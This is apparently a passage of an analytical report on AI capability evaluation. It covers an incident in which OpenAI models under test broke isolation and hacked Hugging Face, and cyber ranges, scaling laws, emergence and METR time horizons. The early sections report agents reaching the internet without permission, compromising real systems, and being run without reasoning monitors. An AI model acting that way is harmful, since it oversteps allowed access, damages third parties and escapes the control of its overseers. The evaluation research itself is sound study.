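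A model's inclination to try something depends on conditions, as its ability does. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise its environment while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A model might therefore be equally able to break in under both set-ups but hardly ever do so under one. If a test recorded only what the model did, the low rate under that set-up would look like a limit on its ability.

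The safeguards failed partly because OpenAI had left many of them out. It wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the test without the protections it uses for customers. It also did not run the monitors that check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had checked the test environment's isolation beforehand and believed that it worked.

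### Warnings that did not reach the right people

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two warnings from the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

A week later, agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says the leaders who handled it did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. They repaired the system, and testing resumed. The leaders lacked a report of what their colleagues had already observed, and a more sensitive test would not have given them one.

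Knowledge was uneven outside the company too. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and that this was an "open secret" among them. Her time on the board put her in a position to know. But she was writing a week after the disclosure, and expecting such an incident eventually is much easier than expecting it in July 2026.

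This weakens the argument from surprise, at least when it starts from the public's reaction. Published tests had already set lower bounds on AI capabilities that were high enough to make the break-in credible. Many of the people it surprised had probably never seen those tests, so their surprise is evidence about what they had read.

### A jump above the trend

People who did follow the tests were also surprised, a few months earlier. Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capability index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared new models with the index's straight-line trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: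 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

An observer who extrapolated the trend in March would have expected a model as strong as Mythos Preview in about November. AISI, the UK institute, likewise reported that the same two models substantially exceeded both of its estimates of how fast cyber abilities were growing. By the time of the break-in, an attentive observer had had three months to adjust. Barry adds that GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the earlier trend.

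The size of the jump is less certain than the index may suggest. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The gap became clear only after harder benchmarks appeared and testers tried the April version.

Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than the average for 2025. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for that work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

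Irregular's results raise a similar doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular rates it only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 and reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws in its evaluation, but Barry describes a very large leap over the previous trend. The two may be measuring different things, since Epoch's index mostly measures the ability to build attacks, while FrontierCyber also requires a model to find the flaw. If Irregular is right, GPT-5.5 already had some of the ability that alarmed people in July.

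I think a narrower version of the argument from surprise still holds here. The existing measures were good enough to make the break-in unsurprising in July, but not good enough in March to predict how strong the next model would be, and they never showed the most that any of these models could do.

### What case reports can prove

A well-documented case proves that an ability exists. For the break-in, OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike help validate its account of what the models did, and Hugging Face investigated its own systems. This is much better evidence than a recollection at a conference. It establishes a lower bound on what many agents can do when they share their work over several days, with a great deal of computing power and few safeguards, but it doesn't establish that one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol could do as much on a customer's budget.

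Case reports are much less useful for estimating how common hidden abilities are, because people choose striking cases to report. Few readers will hear about the 178 FrontierCyber challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve, or about the days it spent on browsers without completing an attack. Nobody keeps a list of the abilities that users looked for in GPT-3 but didn't find. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks at least records failures, so Irregular can report a success rate of about 10%.

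The public record may also leave out cases that a company has not noticed or has kept to itself. Toner points out that no policy in force required anyone to tell the public or the government about the break-in, which became known only because both companies chose to disclose it. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

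As with surprises, a count of hidden abilities means little unless we know how many models people searched and how thoroughly. Finding ten hidden abilities in ten thoroughly searched models would suggest that almost every model has some, but ten among thousands would be hard to interpret because hardly anyone has looked closely at most of them.

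## Training loss and the appearance of new skills

Searching a finished model for one ability after another is slow, and nobody can tell when the search is complete. Working out its abilities from a number the developer already records would be much easier. The best candidate is training loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Developers can forecast it before they train a large model, and it has mostly fallen as models became more capable. But they can't tell from a forecast of the loss which skills the model will have, and in 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster than its earlier trend.

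### What the loss measures

After pretraining, the first long stage of training, testers measure a model's next-token predictions on text that the developer kept out of training. If this text has N tokens, and the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and lower values are better. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that L measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

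Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 4/5. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so L is about 0.77. The perplexity, e raised to the power L, is about 2.15. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

The loss is the same quantity as a forecaster's surprise, averaged over tokens and calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. A loss of 0.77 is 1.11 bits per token, which is about how much space a compression program could use to store the text with the model's predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) relies on this equivalence to argue that most methods in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor.

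### Why developers can forecast the loss

If a developer keeps the same recipe and makes everything bigger, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b),

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are constants fitted to past runs, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. If we subtract L∞ and plot both axes on logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line.

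For example, suppose L∞ is 0.5, b is 0.05, and a small model has a loss of 1.00. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the part of the loss above L∞ by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which lowers the total loss to about 0.95. Using a hundred times the computing power lowers it to about 0.90, and a thousand times to about 0.85. A developer can fit the constants on small runs and then estimate the loss of a large one.

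In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report only tiny deviations from the fit across dozens of data points and several orders of magnitude. They argue that this predictability makes large models a safer investment, since a company can calculate in advance the resources it needs to reach a given loss. To lower the loss, the developer has to increase model size, data and training length together, because whichever is scarce limits the gain.

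Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, L∞, because nobody can predict every word another person will write. L∞ sets an upper bound on performance, but only on the average quality of prediction. Ganguli and colleagues note that it is hard to estimate in advance, and that models may well gain important abilities before reaching it.

### Why a smooth average can hide a new skill

The same 2022 paper was the first clear statement that developers can predict a model's loss but not its specific skills. Its simplest example is three-digit addition, on which OpenAI had tested versions of GPT-3 of different sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion version got 80%.

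Other models showed similar jumps. All versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, little better than guessing, but the full 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. A Google model that wrote programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size. When Google then roughly doubled its size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

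A single skill can change quickly while the average loss stays smooth, because each skill accounts for a tiny part of the text that a model predicts. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

Suppose one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 90%, it has learned to add. Its loss falls by ln(90)/100,000, or about 0.000045, which would not show in a loss reported to three decimal places. A fall of 0.01 could reflect more than 200 new skills of this kind, or no new skill at all if the model had only become slightly better at guessing common words.

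### The dispute over emergence

Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei and his colleagues collected many examples from published tests, including arithmetic.

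In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how testers mark the answers. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and the marker gives credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, scores p¹⁰ on average. Raising p from 50% to 90% therefore raises the score from about 0.1% to about 35%.

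The table shows what happens if the model's average loss on each digit halves again and again.

| Loss per digit | Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

The loss per digit falls steadily, but the whole-answer score stays near zero for the first two rows and then climbs quickly. A tester who gave the first model 1,000 sums would most likely see no correct answers and might conclude that it could not add, even though it got almost half the digits right.

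GPT-3's results fit this account fairly well. If we treat each three-digit sum as three independent digits, whole-answer scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. This estimate is crude, since some sums have four digits and GPT-3 does not process numbers digit by digit. But the last per-digit rise, from 43% to 93%, came with a thirteenfold increase in model size, and it looks much less sudden than the rise from 8% to 80% in whole-answer scores.

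Schaeffer and his colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In a survey of a large collection of tests, they also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two marking rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the correct option received the highest probability.

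A multiple-choice test shows how this second rule can produce a jump. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and a wrong one 34%, so its answer counts as wrong. After a little more training, the figures are 32% and 31%, and the answer counts as right. The model's loss on the correct option has hardly changed. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the model divides its probability among the wrong options, and that division fluctuates between models.

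Wei and colleagues had considered the marking explanation in their paper and thought it incomplete, partly because it does not explain why a model's intermediate steps become good enough. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The Stanford reply is strong evidence against most of the published examples of emergence if the term means that nothing measurable improves before a skill appears. But emergence can also mean that people could not tell from the usual scores when a skill would appear, and the reply mostly explains why they couldn't.

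All-or-nothing marking is also often the right choice. A ten-step attack gives the attacker nothing if it fails at the ninth step. If the steps are independent and the attacker cannot retry, raising the success rate of each step from 70% to 90% raises that of the whole attack from about 3% to 35%. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that change, even if the individual steps improved smoothly.

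Even if a forecaster knows the steps in a ten-step task, any error in her estimate of the model's accuracy per step compounds. If she predicts 80% accuracy per step and the model reaches 88%, she will expect a success rate of 11% and see 28%. For many skills, nobody knows what the steps are until a model has carried them out.

### Predicting skills from smaller models

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores directly. One method is to train a series of small models, fit a curve from computing power to the loss on a particular task, and fit another from that loss to accuracy. This can predict the accuracy of larger models of the same design well on some multiple-choice tests, but less well on tests where accuracy swings between nearby points in the same training run.

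Agents, which take many actions in a row, are harder to predict. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data. Some predict a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as the common factor behind scores on many benchmarks or a rating from people's comparisons of models, and then convert it into a benchmark score. The conversion requires past models' scores on that benchmark, so these methods cannot forecast a skill that nobody has written a test for.

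Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on a particular task, offers earlier warning. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in the 2024 paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning makes a skill appear in smaller models than would otherwise show it. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolating to none, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the skill. They tested this on skills that larger models were already known to have. The method gives a developer some notice about the next model if she already knows which skill to look for, but a fourfold increase in computing power is small.

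All of these methods are also weaker when the training recipe changes. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models using different combinations of the published designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same results with a twelfth of the computing power, and better designs gave them with a bit more than a quarter. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computing power than one in 2019. A scaling law fitted to the old recipe would have predicted none of this reduction. The study covered only small models, so the factors could be quite different for the largest ones.

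### OpenAI's published losses

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about the losses of the best models. On 22 November OpenAI published figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, partly to support a proposal for shared limits on training. It measured every model on the same held-out text from its own code. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that produced the first of OpenAI's major mathematical results.

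These differences look small. The geometric mean of the probability given to the actual next token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the mathematical model. No one could guess from those percentages that the mathematical model would solve famous open problems.

The decline was also very uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the figures, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from other sources, chiefly later training and models that reason before they answer.

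METR analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would have taken almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, reaching it around the start of 2030.

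The factor of seven is uncertain because it depends on how one fits the trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of about four to ten. According to the same article, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

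Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. For example, if a passage has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 900. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens would give a loss of 1.00 per token, although the model predicts the passage equally well. If uncorrected, the change would hide some progress in the early years and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out text is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the bend.

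Testing only on code adds another uncertainty. Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining may come from better choices about how much code to include in the training text. More code would lower the loss on code, but it might not improve predictions on other text as much.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. gw adds that Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the model that appeared near the bend as two years of research coming to fruition together. In this account, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power it had not been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

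The two readings predict different losses. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the mathematical model in 2026, the loss fell by 0.23, or a little under 0.06 a year on average. If OpenAI was only catching up, something like this average may be a better guide than the recent rate, and the loss would be around 0.70 a year after reaching 0.76. If the acceleration continues, it would be about 0.60. By late 2027 we should have a fairly good idea which prediction is closer.

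A change in the yearly rate does not mean that scaling laws failed, because they relate loss to computing power, data and recipe, while METR's lines relate it to time. OpenAI may have known fairly accurately what loss each run would produce. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, to help separate larger runs from better recipes. Outsiders don't have that chart, and for them even loss, the most predictable quantity in AI, changed pace without warning. Anyone who had extended OpenAI's past trend through 2026 would have been badly wrong.

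### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks such as writing code and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

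Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how much this matters. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. A line drawn through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to convert loss into ability would predict a score of about 128 for o3, 21 points too low.

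The spread is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Some of the difference also comes from how the models are used, since o1 and o3 write out long reasoning before they answer and GPT-4o does not.

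In the 2026 figures, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's general capability index nor METR's own showed a matching acceleration. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR offers a related explanation for this. It suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly at this and its later ones mainly at prediction, the indices could have risen steadily. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its full reports.

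If the hypothesis is right, ability depends on at least three things: the loss L, the later training T, and the conditions of use B, which include the amount of reasoning. An upper bound for models with a loss of 0.90 would be the highest ability that any T and B could produce from that loss. Someone who had studied only GPT-4o in 2024 might have put this bound near 127. The later models showed that it was at least 149, and nobody knows how much higher ability could go with another training method. Even a perfect measurement of loss therefore cannot establish that a model is unable to do something.

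The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, made the broader claim that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's loss scale. That may be true, but most people couldn't have made such a prediction because OpenAI had not published the scale. Now that it is public, anyone who believes that loss determines ability can predict what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do, and check the prediction when such a model appears.

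## Task tests, time horizons and ability scales

Testers can also measure ability directly, by giving a model tasks and counting how many it completes. The count alone is not very informative, because 60% on an easy test may reflect less ability than 20% on a hard one. METR's time horizon accounts for this by measuring a task's difficulty in the hours a human needs to complete it, and it has become one of the best-known measures of AI progress. In 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models' abilities, as did several other tests.

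### From tasks to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. By early 2026, METR was calculating it from 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest task took a person about a second, and the longest took between 20 and 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

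An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. If t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

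If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 56% on eight-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. It would still complete more than a third of the 30-hour tasks, although the word "horizon" may suggest a point beyond which a model fails.

Success rates also vary widely between tasks of the same length, which the 50% figure doesn't show. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at one task were all successes or all failures. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and length determined the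 chance of success, so something other than length must account for much of a task's difficulty.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) points out that METR's curve is a convenient shape, not one based on a theory of why models fail. The paper compares it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time, as it would if a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. The two curves rank models almost identically and give similar horizons, but their predictions for longer tasks can differ enormously. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 20% success on 120-hour tasks, while exponential decay predicts 0.1%. A suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours cannot show which prediction is right.

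### Why the upper end of the interval widens

A horizon estimate becomes unstable when the model fails only a few tasks. For example, suppose the 20 longest tasks in a suite are each 16 hours long. If we estimate the horizon from these alone and fix β at 1, the horizon is 16 hours times the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

| Tasks solved out of 20 | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
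| 10 | 16 hours |
| 11 | 20 hours |
| 15 | 48 hours |
| 18 | 144 hours |
| 19 | 304 hours |
| 20 | no finite estimate |

The eleventh success adds about four hours to the estimate, and the nineteenth adds 160. If the model's true success rate is 50%, it will usually solve 6 to 14 of the tasks, which gives a horizon of 7 to 37 hours. If its true rate is 90%, it will usually solve 15 to 20, which gives a horizon of 48 hours or more, and one faulty task can double the estimate.

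METR's real estimates are steadier than this because the shorter tasks help to determine the slope, but they have the same problem. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But for Opus 4.6, released the next month, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

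The lower end of the range is much less affected, because a model that has solved most of a set of 16-hour tasks has shown that it can do such tasks. For Opus 4.6, the lower end was only a factor of 2.3 below the estimate.

### How far the number depends on the analysis

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which stretches its upper end. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and crosses 50% earlier. The 80% horizon has a related defect, which METR explains in an earlier note (METR, 2026). The curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model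 that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

For Opus 4.6, other reasonable curves gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and a factor of two at 80%. The choice of tasks mattered more. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done extremely well on a few public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

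The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual times lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

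ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR leaves out people who failed a task, and if they would have needed longer than those who succeeded, the tasks are harder than their recorded lengths suggest. Including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suspects there is such an error because stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

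We therefore know how fast the time horizon has grown much better than we know how long it is. Forecasters can tolerate the uncertainty about its length, but someone who wants to rule out that an AI system can do a particular task needs to know the length.

Nguyen and Fithian also dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They estimated each task's difficulty from all the models' results, then compared it with the task's length. Difficulty hardly rose for tasks between about two and 30 minutes long. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's for the strongest models, so the finding mostly changes the account of progress in the GPT-4 era.

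The same thing could happen again above 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the old relationship to hold. If difficulty barely increases between 30-hour and 300-hour tasks, a small improvement could enable a model to complete tasks across the whole range, but if it increases steeply, progress could appear to stall. We cannot infer from results on shorter tasks how steeply difficulty increases in this range.

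### METR's longer tasks and judgement tasks

METR addressed part of this problem on 20 November. In their title, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as both rapidly improving and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones and that some are more open-ended. On tasks that a program can mark, time horizons continued to grow exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, as mentioned earlier.

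Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which its researchers graded, and to score philosophical arguments. METR employees found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while those of a year ago were clearly below it. Presumably a test can meet that bar without being good enough for METR's own staff to use.

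Training is one likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. Performance on such tasks is also harder to measure, because experts have to read and grade each answer. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

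### Simulated company networks

AISI, the UK institute, tests a different kind of long task. Its experts build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services with security flaws. In each range, an attacker must carry out a sequence of steps, starting from initial access. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps. AISI's ranges have had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert.

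In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The test allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

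AISI also had to revise its trend estimates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks completed with 80% reliability. That figure was measured with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the largest budget on "The Last Ones".

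AISI then built a more difficult network, Zero Energy, with hardened security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised the network without help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Both Astra models did original security research during the attacks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended.

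Success in every run on the hardest network came less than eight months after the first success on the small, weakly defended one. A tester with only GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have seen repeated failures and could not have told from them how soon a successor would succeed.

### Predicting tasks that nobody has tested

Since testers can never try every task, they would like to infer results on untested tasks from results on tested ones. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

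P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty of the question has a 73% chance, and a model two units above it has 88%. With a = 3, one unit is enough for 95%.

A computer program estimates abilities and difficulties together from a large table of right and wrong answers. Not every model has to answer every question, because the questions that models share link them to one another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a similar approach to put models on one scale even if they took different benchmarks. METR's horizon is closely related to ECI. When Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability this way and rescaled it, the results were almost identical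 to METR's published horizons. The main difference is that ECI's units have no equivalent in human hours, which lets it combine many more benchmarks.

The formula can predict how a new model will do on an old question. Results on a new question are harder to predict, because its difficulty b is unknown until some models have attempted it. The exception is when something like human working time predicts b. If every model has failed a question, the data show that its difficulty is high but set no upper limit on it. Likewise, if a model has answered every question correctly, the formula alone sets no upper limit on its ability. A saturated test therefore causes the same problem on an ability scale as on METR's curve.

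A single θ also implies that if one model is better than another on one question, it is better on all of them (as long as a is positive). Real models are less consistent. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress, and on three, including ECI and METR's horizon, models that reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which is based on a benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has neglected such conditions, though it also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

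Even the units of ability scales are doubtful. A rise from 20 to 21 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 31, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 131 on an ability index is the same improvement as one from 150 to 151. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that every available measure has this defect, and that a small change in a benchmark score may reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. Scores can still rank models reasonably well. But if a model scores ten points below a dangerous level, even if that level is known, we cannot tell how much its ability would have to improve to reach it.

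Lexin Zhou and colleagues replaced the single difficulty number with 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). Each scale describes a demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a scientific field, or coping with something unfamiliar. A language model reads the question and rates each demand from 0 to 5 according to written criteria. The tested model's profile gives its ability on each scale, which is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Because the ratings come from the question itself, they can help predict success on a question no model has attempted, and they did so fairly well even on held-out benchmarks.

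For example, a profile might show that a model reasons well but knows little chemistry. A tester could then expect it to fail a question that needs advanced chemistry, whatever its average score. This resembles an engineer's reasoning about a bridge more than counting successes does. But the prediction applies to the model under the conditions of the test. If a user gives the model a chemistry textbook, the question still requires the same knowledge, but the model may now be able to answer it.

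### Why one score gives no general limit

Any inference from tested tasks to untested ones relies on a theory of what the ability is and how it shows in answers. Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson argue this in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025), and they want evaluators to state the theory first and derive the measurement from it. Nguyen and Fithian give a checklist of five questions for scales such as METR's: whether the tasks represent real ones, whether one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well, whether human time means the same thing for every task and is measured well, whether human time predicts success, and whether an equal increase means the same everywhere on the scale. They examine only the last two and assume favourable answers to the others.

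To infer a limit on a model's abilities from a failure, the theory would have to imply that a model that fails task A must also fail task B. Such inferences often work for people, since someone who cannot add fractions almost certainly cannot solve differential equations. For models, even the plausible rule that failure on a short task implies failure on a longer one is false. Opus 4.6 failed some tasks of a few minutes and completed others of more than eight hours.

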